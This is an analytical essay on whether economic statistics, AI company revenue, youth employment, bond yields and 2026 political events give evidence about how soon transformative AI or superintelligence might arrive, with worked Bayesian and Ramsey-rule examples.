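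Suppose growth averages more than 3.3% over the five years. Based on the economists' median forecast, this has a 50% chance of happening in the rapid scenario. Its overall chance is about 30% if the overall forecast follows a bell curve centred on 2.5% with the pooled spread. By Bayes' rule, growth above 3.3% would then raise the probability of the rapid scenario from 14% to 0.14 × 0.50/0.30, or about 23%. Growth below 3.3% would lower it to about 10%. On the value-of-information measure used for conditional trees, learning whether growth exceeded 3.3% scores under 4% of the maximum.

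It would also come very late, because statisticians can't publish average growth for 2025–2029 until early 2030, and the survey's scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. By then, people could test directly whether AI can outperform every freelance programmer.

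## Economic statistics and company revenue as indicators

GDP growth is weak evidence about superintelligence, and it arrives late. Economists can do somewhat better by watching many statistics together, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab does every month with its Transformation Tracker. Forecasters who want earlier evidence have turned to AI companies' revenue, which is growing much faster than anything in the national accounts.

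### How the Transformation Tracker works

The tracker follows 12 American statistics that should rise if AI starts to drive explosive growth. Stanford Digital Economy Lab rates each one in five steps:

1. Adjust the statistic so that a rise points towards transformation. A share s becomes log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit, so the team can treat it like a growth rate.
2. Fit a straight-line trend to data from (usually) 1997 to 2019, allowing for the fact that a high reading tends to follow another high reading.
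3. Simulate many alternative histories from that trend and refit the trend to each, which shows how uncertain the original fit was.
4. Continue each simulated history past 2019, centred on the trend's level in 2010 instead of on a trend that keeps rising or falling.
5. Compare the latest one-year average with the simulated ones. A value at or below the 20th percentile is contradictory evidence, one from the 80th to just below the 95th is mild evidence, and one at the 95th or above is strong evidence. Anything else is neutral.

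The table gives the readings for 1 July 2026.

| Indicator | Evidence | Recent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth (output growth that labour and capital don't explain) | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of spending on electronics, across the supply chain | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
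| The highest such share in any industry | Neutral | Flat, below an earlier peak |
| Growth in energy consumption | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Real 10-year interest rate | Mild | Elevated |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to the levels of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above average |
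| Capital's share of income | Strong | Still on a long upward trend |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong | Still on a long upward trend |

The lab's overall verdict was "no decisive evidence of transformation". In May, seven readings had been neutral and three mild. Only the interest rate had changed category since then, and the lab's comment on it stayed the same, so the rate had probably just crossed a cut-off.

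An indicator that merely fluctuates around its 2010 level has a 20% chance of reading mild or strong. If 12 such indicators were independent, six or more would do so only about 2% of the time. The July count is less impressive than this calculation makes it look, because the indicators are far from independent. A boom in data centres could raise the share of information equipment, electricity generation and perhaps interest rates together. The calculation also assumes that the indicators had no trend already, which is false for both of the strong ones.

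### Trends older than modern AI

Suppose a statistic has risen by 0.5 points a year since the 1990s, varies around that trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, and continues to do so. If the simulations hold it at its 2010 level, their 95th percentile is 4.9 points above that level, and the trend reaches it in about 2020. By 2026 the trend is 8 points above the 2010 level, and the chance of a strong reading, meaning one above the 95th percentile, is about 85%. Even if transformative AI made a strong reading certain, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.85, or about 1.2. If the simulations followed the rising trend instead, the false-alarm rate would be 5%.

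The lab deliberately chose the flat trend so that the persistence of an existing trend would count as evidence, and so that an indicator that had been falling before 2019 would have to recover lost ground before it counted. This is reasonable in that, if computers have been slowly replacing labour since the 1990s, extrapolating the trend would treat that process as normal and hide it. But a slow process that has lasted 30 years is poor evidence that superintelligence is a few years away.

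Nordhaus applied seven tests for an approaching singularity in a 2015 version of his paper, and only two were positive: capital's share of income and information capital's share of the capital stock. These closely resemble the two strong readings of 2026. Nordhaus warned that housing or measurement errors might account for part of the rise in capital's share of income. In his simulation, economic growth passes 20% a year at about the time that this share passes 80%. At the recent rate of increase (0.47 percentage points a year), the United States would reach 80% in about 2100, so this indicator could be positive 85 years before a singularity.

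A rise in the share of income going to AI could also mislead, because it can happen even if AI remains a tool. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models such a future, in which scarce human thinking limits growth. AI's share of income rises at first in this model, then falls back.

Holding the trend flat has the opposite effect on information equipment, whose share fell from 2000 to 2015. That indicator had to reverse a decline to get its mild rating, so it may be more informative than either strong reading. But the share has only returned to its level around the dot-com boom, which did not lead to explosive growth. The lab could show the test with the trend held flat and with it extended, so readers could see which ratings depend on that choice.

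The tracker can also miss real changes. Suppose annual growth normally averages 2.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A mild reading would then need growth of about 3.8%, and a strong one about 5%. The economists in Karger's survey expected growth of 3.3% under rapid AI progress. The tracker would rate that growth as neutral. The lab says it prefers direct measures of economic impact to leading ones, so late detection is partly a result of the tracker's design.

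The lab leaves out the ratio of capital to output because theory doesn't determine whether a high or a low ratio counts as evidence of a singularity. In one of his tests, Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise before a singularity, found that it had fallen by 0.5% a year from 1960 to 1990 and by 1.2% a year in the 1990s, and counted this as a negative result. But the ratio could also fall once machines drive growth, so a percentile cut-off would be useless.

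Federal Reserve researchers have drawn similar conclusions from the official figures. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) found limited signs that AI had broadly transformed output and employment. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that AI has had only a small effect on productivity so far, and attributed the recent pickup mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

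### Using revenue to date the Automated Coder

AI companies' revenue has changed far more than these statistics have. Second Thoughts' *Anecdotes Everywhere, Evidence Almost Nowhere* (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion in mid-2026, up from $1 billion at the start of 2025. The mid-2026 figure was still only 0.037% of the world economy.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used revenue as one of the AI Futures Project's three methods for dating the Automated Coder. They relate it to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number. Revenue at the leading company has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index:

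R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15)

Here E is the index, R is annualised revenue, and E₀ and R₀ are their present values. The forecasters guess how much revenue the leading company will have when it first gets an Automated Coder, and the formula converts that guess into an index score. They then use their wider model to estimate when AI will reach that score. Using the index lets them account for a slowdown in data-centre construction, or for AI speeding up its own development, which a plain extrapolation over time would miss.

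In August 2026 the index was 161 and rising by 15 points a year, which implies tenfold annual revenue growth. The forecasters expected growth to slow soon and used a median of five- to sevenfold growth a year. The table shows how long a company with $47 billion in revenue would take to reach two possible thresholds, neither of which is the project's own figure.

| Revenue growth per year | Years to $1 trillion | Years to $10 trillion |
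|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 6 times | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 4 times | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 2 times | 4.4 | 7.7 |

If revenue keeps growing sixfold each year, a tenfold error in the threshold moves the predicted date by only 1.3 years. This is the method's main attraction, since nobody knows the right threshold. But if revenue only doubles each year, the same error moves the date by more than three years.

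So the forecast depends mostly on how long the growth lasts. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues tried a cruder version that started from $20 billion, multiplied by 4.1 each year, and reached $100 trillion at the end of 2031. They admitted that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually levelled off. Second Thoughts calculated that if Anthropic's growth rate continued, the company would account for the entire world economy by the end of 2029, and said this obviously won't happen.

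If superintelligence were decades away, AI revenue might follow an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling. Its growth rate would be r(1 − R/K), where r is the initial rate, R is current revenue and K is the ceiling. The blogger thezvi reported in *AI #190* that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. With a ceiling of $1 trillion, which is less than 1% of world output, a company that would otherwise grow sixfold a year would still be growing more than fivefold at that level of revenue. The revenue figures for 2026 are therefore consistent with both a very successful software industry and the start of something much bigger. They will become more informative once revenue reaches several hundred billion dollars, where the S-shaped curve would be clearly below an exponential one.

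### Why revenue and capability can diverge

A comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) suggests a more natural threshold, the point at which AI coding revenue passes the combined income of all software engineers. But AI could automate an entire profession without earning close to its wage bill, because competition tends to push prices down towards the cost of computing. If two million engineers each earned $150,000, their combined income would be $300 billion. AI that did all of their work at a tenth of the price would bring in only $30 billion.

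Revenue can also grow without any improvement in AI. It is the product of a company's total computing power, the share used to serve customers, and the revenue per unit of computing power in that share. If a company doubles its computing power, raises the share serving customers from 30% to 60%, and earns 1.5 times as much per unit, its revenue grows sixfold with the same models. The company can't double that share again, because it is already above half.

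Investment cycles affect revenue too. *Understanding AI's 19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that capital spending by Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft equalled 2.3% of American GDP over the first nine months of 2026, up from 1.33% in 2025. Capital spending now exceeds operating cash flow at all of these companies except Microsoft. Some of the AI industry's customers are start-ups spending investors' money, so if investors lost confidence, revenue and investment could fall together.

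In *Russell's Teapot*, the economist Servaas Storm (2026) argued in April that the boom had peaked and a crash was near, citing a developing price war and AI firms that could not recover their costs. His timing looks wrong, since by November, according to Understanding AI, revenue had more than kept pace with investment. Even if a crash came, it would be evidence about AI companies' finances and much weaker evidence about whether their research was working. The surviving companies would be able to continue with cheap chips and laid-off engineers.

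The AI Futures Project made a large change to its forecasts in November 2026 for reasons other than revenue. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the likely arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027 after METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given this milestone only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

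### Jobs for young workers

In *AI 2027*, the market for junior programmers is in turmoil by late 2026. Total employment is too broad to test this prediction, but payroll data can show which workers are losing jobs. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses records from 25,000 firms with 4.6 million sampled workers in November 2022. The lab sorted more than 730 occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could affect. The table gives annual changes in employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to April 2026.

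| Workers | Least exposed occupations | Most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +2.0% | +1.1% |
| Ages 22 to 25 | +2.0% | −3.8% |

Over the whole period, employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 12%. These workers made up so little of the workforce that total employment hardly changed. Their employment did worse in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, but the lab found no clear pattern in occupations where people mostly work alongside it. This difference fits an effect of AI better than it fits a general slump in hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose method the lab largely follows, also found that neither interest rates nor remote work explained the pattern, and that it remained when they left out the technology industry.

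Other studies complicate this explanation. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary of the research, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it was no stronger at firms that encouraged staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler, unlike Brynjolfsson's team, found that remote work could account for the fall in junior hiring. Tucker found that hiring of early-career workers fell after ChatGPT came out, but that some of the decline may have begun earlier. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment. The Stanford lab (2026) wrote in August that no single study, including its own, was definitive.

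Even if AI is the cause, an occupation can collapse without superintelligence being near. Nordhaus mentions the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once and were in great demand until mechanical calculators replaced them after about 1900. AI that was good at routine programming and never got much better could do the same to junior programmers. A decline that spread to experienced workers and to many unrelated occupations would be harder to explain this way. So far Stanford has found only muted signs of the pattern in workers up to age 34.

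The unemployment rate is probably too coarse to be a useful indicator. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy up to 2030. In its modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by only 0.1 percentage points, the smallest change that the published rate can show. AI also adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

### Adoption and profits

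Second Thoughts cites Census Bureau figures showing that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, but considers the number almost meaningless. There is some justification for this, since a firm that uses a chatbot to write its newsletter counts the same as one that has automated its accounts department. Carollo and colleagues found that adoption was growing quickly in 2026, but that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all.

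Surveys of workers are not much clearer. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* dashboard, one survey shows a recent fall in AI use at work, while two others show continued growth towards 50%.

Useful technologies such as email and spreadsheets spread steadily through offices, so a steady rise in AI adoption from 18% would be unsurprising even if superintelligence were decades away. It would be just as unsurprising if superintelligence were a year away, because a company can automate its own research whether or not a dentist's office uses a chatbot. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and a jump to 50% would not change it much. It would be more useful to survey firms on how much of their work AI completes without anyone checking it.

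Profits should be a stricter test, because firms can't raise them just by experimenting with AI. In *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*, Linford (2026) reported in October that the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo had found flat profit margins across 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Margins may stay flat even if AI is useful, because competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers. But each worker should then still produce more, and the economist also found flat inflation-adjusted revenue per worker.

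The flat margins at those 493 companies are evidence against large gains at most companies so far. They should lower the forecast of someone who expected AI to transform ordinary businesses well before superintelligence. Someone who expects the decisive progress to happen inside a few AI companies would expect flat margins at the others in 2026 whether superintelligence is near or 40 years away, so the margins give that person little reason to change their forecast.

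## Bond prices as a forecast of transformative AI

The price of a 30-year government bond depends on what investors expect over the next 30 years, so it might show that they expect transformative AI long before revenue, payrolls or profit margins change. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that bond prices would provide this early signal, and that investors did not seem to expect transformative AI.

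### Why riches and extinction should both raise interest rates

The argument concerns the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. Economists often start from the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption over the same period. ρ measures how much people discount the future, which includes the chance that they won't live to see it. θ measures how much they dislike uneven consumption across years. If θ is 1, someone who will consume 10% more next year values an extra dollar next year about 10% less than an extra dollar today.

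Suppose ρ is 1% and θ is 1. With expected growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If expected growth rises to 10%, the rate rises to 11%. With θ at 2, the same change would raise the rate from 5% to 21%. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so the rate has to rise until enough of them are willing to lend.

Long-term interest rates should change years before growth does. If everyone learned today that growth would stay at 2% for ten years and then run at 10% for twenty, average growth over the 30 years would be 7.3%. With θ at 1, the 30-year rate would immediately rise from 3% to 8.3%, while the ten-year rate would stay at 3%.

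Expected extinction raises ρ instead of g. Chow and colleagues imagine someone who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year. If this person borrows $10 at zero interest, they expect to repay only $5, so they will want to borrow until the rate reaches 100%. A 5% annual chance of extinction would add roughly five percentage points to the rate. Interest rates therefore rise whether investors expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone, so a forecaster who watches rates doesn't need to know which outcome investors expect.

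Uncertainty works in the opposite direction, because people save more when they might become poorer. If growth follows a bell curve with variance V, the rule becomes:

r = ρ + θg − ½θ²V

With ρ at 1%, θ at 2, expected growth of 2% and a standard deviation of 2 points, the rate is 4.9%. If expected growth doubles to 4% but the standard deviation rises to 15 points, the rate falls to 4.5%. News about AI could therefore raise expected growth but lower interest rates if it also made people much less sure of their future incomes.

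### What investors would have to believe

Chow and colleagues quantify the argument with a model in which transformative AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year. The table shows how much higher the 30-year real rate would be than if there were no prospect of such AI.

| Investors' probability of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
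| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |

The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and no real rate in Chow and colleagues' data had ever exceeded 5%. This is strong evidence that investors as a group did not share the most aggressive forecasts, but much weaker evidence about the bottom two rows of the table. The 30-year rate rose by two percentage points during 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy, so a one-point effect from expectations about AI would be hard to detect.

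By 31 March 2026 the rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the historical range. Halperin gave this figure in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), where he called the method a "simple gut check" that could rule out an extreme near-term acceleration but could not easily detect growth of 5%. He also thought technology companies' borrowing for data centres was probably already pushing rates up. A moderate rise, like the one behind the mild reading on Stanford's tracker, could therefore come from an investment boom that ends in disappointment.

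### Do interest rates follow expected growth?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates using surveys in which professional forecasters predicted growth and inflation ten years ahead, covering 89 countries. In countries with inflation-linked bonds, one extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. When they instead calculated real rates by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields, which let them include many more countries, the difference was only 0.19 points.

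They put more trust in a comparison of changes over time, because errors in measuring the level of real rates matter less there. In those estimates, real rates rose by an average of 0.53 points for each one-point rise in expected growth. At that rate, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% would add about four points to real rates, half as much as in the example above. Changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. The relationship seems genuine, but in ordinary times other influences on rates are stronger, and applying it to 30% growth is a huge extrapolation.

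A June 2026 version of the paper again found that medium-term real rates are higher where expected and actual growth are higher, according to Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026). Earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship, but they used shorter-term rates, other measures of inflation, or both.

The evidence on extinction is less direct. Chow and colleagues cite research in Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives. They also cite a study of Huntington's disease, in which people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show how bond markets respond to a threat to everyone.

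### Either investors expect no such AI, or they are wrong

Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors are right that transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or bonds are badly mispriced and anyone who knows better can make money. If real rates rose by three percentage points, American government bonds with an average duration of four years would lose about 12% of their value. On $17 trillion of privately held bonds, that is about $2 trillion, slightly more than half of it from bonds with more than ten years to maturity. The team rounded this down to $1 trillion, and thought it unlikely that professional investors would overlook so much.

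However, an investor who is right about AI may never enjoy the profit, because it would be worthless if transformative AI killed everyone and would hardly matter if it made everyone rich. A bet on rising rates pays off in time only if other people come to expect transformative AI well before it arrives. *AI 2027* leaves about five months for this, between OpenBrain's public release in July and superintelligence in December. An informed investor could instead spend more now, but nobody is rich enough to move world interest rates that way. Millions of ordinary savers would have to spend more too, so the 30-year rate may reflect their beliefs more than those of the best-informed investors.

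Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, arguing that the bet fails only if AI takes over very suddenly and market prices don't reflect the prospect until then. They also pointed out that someone can borrow at today's low rates and spend the money immediately, which is worthwhile even if prices never correct. That is good advice for a person who expects transformative AI soon, but lenders limit how much any individual can borrow, so this strategy does little to explain how a few such people would correct the price of government debt.

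Low rates should therefore lower a forecast more if investors would be likely to know that superintelligence was coming. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving by 2030. The forecaster sees a 60% chance that investors would already have pushed rates far above 2.75% if it is coming by then, and a 1% chance that rates would be that high if it isn't. Because rates are not that high, the forecast should fall from 30% to 15%. If the 60% estimate were 10% instead, the forecast would fall only to 28%.

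### Reasons to save before transformative AI

The Ramsey argument also assumes that an extra dollar will be worth much less after transformative AI. In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, Decker (2025) objected that growth brings better and new products, as well as more of the old ones. If AI leads to a treatment that adds 20 healthy years to someone's life, that person might wish they had saved more, however cheap everything else has become. People who expect such products would save more now, which could lower interest rates. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods can break the link between growth and interest rates, though expected extinction would still raise rates.

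Savings could also determine who owns the AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, which gives every household a strong reason to save. In the model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition, even though more saving might be expected to lower them. Households also accept lower returns on productive capital.

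A year later the same economist reached the opposite result with a model whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In this model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises from 6% to over 20%. Unlike the simple Ramsey rule, the model assumes that AI affects people unequally. If the people who set the price of safe bonds own few shares and fear for their wages, they will want to save more even as the economy booms.

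In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, Chow and colleagues reject AI companies' share prices as a better signal than bond prices, although investors who expected rapid AI progress have made a lot of money from the shares. In the simplest case, the price of a share is P = D/r, where D is annual profit per share and r is the rate at which investors discount it. If transformative AI tripled a company's annual profit from $3 to $9 per share but raised r from 3% to 11%, the price would fall from $100 to about $82. The price would fall further if investors expected extinction, and a government might seize the company's profits. AI share prices are probably a good guide to how much AI companies are expected to sell. But, like revenue, they would also rise if AI were only a very profitable software industry.

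### How bonds react to new models

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI. Andrews and Farboodi avoided some of this difficulty by looking at changes around particular dates. They chose 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and measured yields on American government bonds, both ordinary and inflation-linked. (A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, so it falls when the price rises.)

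Bond yields fell around the releases of AI models, by more than ten basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) on average at some maturities, and remained lower about six weeks later. The Ramsey rule suggests that yields should have risen if good news about AI raised expected growth. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

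Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases with a question on Metaculus about when general AI would arrive. Around 17 of the releases the median forecast moved to an earlier date, and around the other 13 it moved to a later one. To see whether chance could explain the changes in yields, they used these tests:

- They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each calendar year as the real releases, and checked how often random dates produced changes as extreme.
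- They kept the release dates fixed and shifted the whole series of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. This allows for companies timing their releases in response to each other, but it leaves out releases after early July 2025.
- They ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus forecast moved and by how far yields moved, and checked whether the two rankings matched.

The table gives p-values for the first two tests, corrected for the number of bonds examined. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect, so small values are evidence of an effect. Each window is the number of trading days before and after a release.

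| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with later forecasts | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The ranking test also found that yields fell more in the shorter window when forecasts moved further forward (p = 0.003). It found no significant relationship in the longer window (p = 0.441). The immediate reaction is therefore better established than the six-week decline. The windows also overlap heavily, since 16 of the 30 dates are in 2025.

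The finding held up under several checks. OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, for example, so the collapse could have affected yields around that date. But leaving out any one, two or three dates did not reverse the fall in yields around the 17 releases, though some omissions made it statistically insignificant. The fall also remained at long maturities after Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. The S&P 500 and shares in the chip maker Nvidia mostly moved as they would around random dates, which weakens the case that AI shares are the better signal.

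### What the fall in yields could mean

Taken literally, the simplest model implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. With θ at 2, the Ramsey rule turns that into a fall of about 0.098 points in the interest rate. Thirty such releases would lower expected growth by 1.47 points, which is most of a normal growth rate of about 2%. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid AI progress made investors that pessimistic. Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider several alternatives:

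| Explanation | Why good news about AI would lower yields | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker economy | People expect to be poorer, so they save more | Falls |
| Extreme outcomes less likely | People see less chance of extinction, or of such abundance that money stops mattering, so saving is more worthwhile | Could stay the same |
| Shift of wealth | AI enriches shareholders, while the people who price safe bonds fear for their incomes | Can rise |
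| Savings glut | The gains go to wealthy households, which save much of them | Can rise |
| Safer public debt | Faster growth improves the government's finances, so lenders demand less compensation for risk | Rises |

They have some evidence against two of these explanations. A change only in the chance of an extreme outcome would have affected ordinary and inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity equally, but their relative prices moved at long maturities. If government debt had become safer, the price of insurance against an American default should have fallen, but it showed no strong pattern. The data can't distinguish between the other explanations.

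None of the explanations shows why yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the releases counted as bad news may not have been bad news. Another Metaculus forecast, the probability of human-level AI before 2040, still rose by an average of half a percentage point around the 13 releases that pushed back the forecast date for general AI, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. This is weak evidence, because that forecast was already above 95% by late 2023 and had little room to rise.

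The interpretation of the study has changed more than its main finding. An earlier version by Andrews and Farboodi, which covered only model releases from 2023 and 2024, also found that yields fell. Andrews and Farboodi interpreted the fall as lower expected growth, a smaller chance of extreme outcomes, or both. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title with one word, "No", followed by that version's abstract. The 2026 version concludes that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because new models move the prices of bonds that have no direct connection with AI.

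The later conclusion is reasonable but incomplete. Investors seem to react to new models, but the basic theory did not predict the direction of the reaction, so it can't show whether they expect a boom, a slump or a change in who gets the income. The reaction also weakens the argument from low interest rates. Suppose the forecaster who went from 30% to 15% now thinks that informed investors would be as likely to push rates down as up. The chance of very high rates if superintelligence is coming then falls from 60% to 30%, and their absence lowers the forecast only from 30% to 23%.

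### A scenario that moved the market

Market prices are an independent check on a scenario only if the scenario hasn't influenced them. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written as if from June 2028. In it, AI agents have replaced large numbers of white-collar workers, and consumer spending has collapsed. The next day the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points. TheStreet, a financial news site, named the essay as the main reason, though Citrini had said clearly that it was not a prediction.

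Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. "Partly" is right, because investors were also worried about President Trump's efforts to preserve his tariffs, which another column on TheStreet called a negative influence that day. But the losses fit the essay better than the tariffs, since software, payments and delivery companies fell sharply while retailers and Apple, which depend heavily on imports, held up. *Mr. Market’s Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026), written during Monday's trading, also reported that people were blaming the essay for the fall in software and financial shares.

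Later that week the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, which Lichtenberg (2026) covered for Fortune in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Halperin also doubted the essay's economics, since the income that workers lose has to go to someone. He took the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look. But it also slightly weakens his argument about bonds, which relies on prices already reflecting public information. If a hypothetical story could move share prices this much, many investors had probably not thought through the possibilities it described.

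A fall in software shares after such a scenario is published is weak evidence for the scenario, because the scenario itself may have caused the fall. Prices from before publication avoid this problem. A single essay may affect long-term bonds less than software shares, but companies also release new models with much publicity. Some of the fall in yields that Andrews and Farboodi measured could therefore be a response to what people were saying about AI rather than to what the models could do.

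## Political events as indicators

Investors usually see a new model when a company releases it, but in *AI 2027* officials get a briefing on OpenBrain's unreleased model in February 2027. A sudden policy change could therefore be the first public sign of progress inside a company. It could also result from an election campaign or a personal quarrel, so an observer has to work out why the government acted.

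### Dated political predictions and their outcomes

The table lists the main dated political predictions in *AI 2027* and in Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness".

| Prediction | Source | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China starts merging its AI projects and gives them priority for chips | *AI 2027* | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| The US military contracts directly with the leading AI company | *AI 2027* | Late 2026 | Agreements with eight companies in May |
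| Many people fear for their jobs, and 10,000 protest in Washington | *AI 2027* | Late 2026 | Opinion of AI worsened, but few people called it a top problem |
| AI becomes the administration's second priority, and officials discuss nationalisation | *AI 2027* | February 2027 | Not yet due |
| The White House tightens chip export controls and plans for seizing rivals' data centres | *AI 2027* | August 2027 | Not yet due |
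| A government project to build advanced AI is under way | "Situational Awareness" | Late 2026 to 2028 | No such project, but the deadline has not passed |

The prediction about China is the clearest miss. In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Chinese companies begin by sharing research, and over the next year their best researchers merge into one group. By mid-2026 this group has almost half of China's computing power for AI and receives over 80% of new chips. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August that it would probably have heard if anything like this had happened. In March, traders in Manifold's market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gave the nationalisation of Chinese AI research a 9% chance.

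This failed prediction should barely change a forecast of superintelligence. Suppose China had a 15% chance of consolidating by August if superintelligence is coming by 2030, and an 8% chance if it isn't. The absence of consolidation then lowers a 30% forecast to 28%. It is stronger evidence against the scenario's account of an arms race. Outsiders might also miss the early stages of a Chinese programme. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* notes that mainstream coverage left out the race between the two countries, although it warns against reading too much into one case.

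The military prediction in *AI 2027* came true early. In its June fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House (2026) dated the agreements to May and said they would put the companies' AI on classified networks. But the Pentagon had already awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in mid-2025, a few months after the scenario came out. The agreements are weak evidence about whether superintelligence is near, because armies buy useful software either way.

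The AI Futures Project's largest error was about public attention to AI. Different measures of that attention disagree, since people can dislike or even fear a technology and still vote on other issues. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become cooler towards AI after two years of improving attitudes. In a poll by the magazine The Argument, a quarter of voters thought humanity could go extinct because of AI yet did not rank AI as an important issue, and only 6% put it among their top two issues.

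Forecasters have also lowered their expectations. In August 2025, the estimate on Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) was that 19.3% of Americans would name AI or computer technology as the most important problem in January 2028. By July 2026, the estimate had fallen to 11.7%. Even that would be a large increase. One reason forecasters gave for expecting a low figure was that all technology issues together had stayed below 0.5% for three years.

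### What the US government did in 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The administration reportedly finished the details in early August but kept them secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked Trump in September to publish them.

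The government took much stronger action on 12 June, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the order, which relied on export-control powers, came from the Commerce Department. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called this the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

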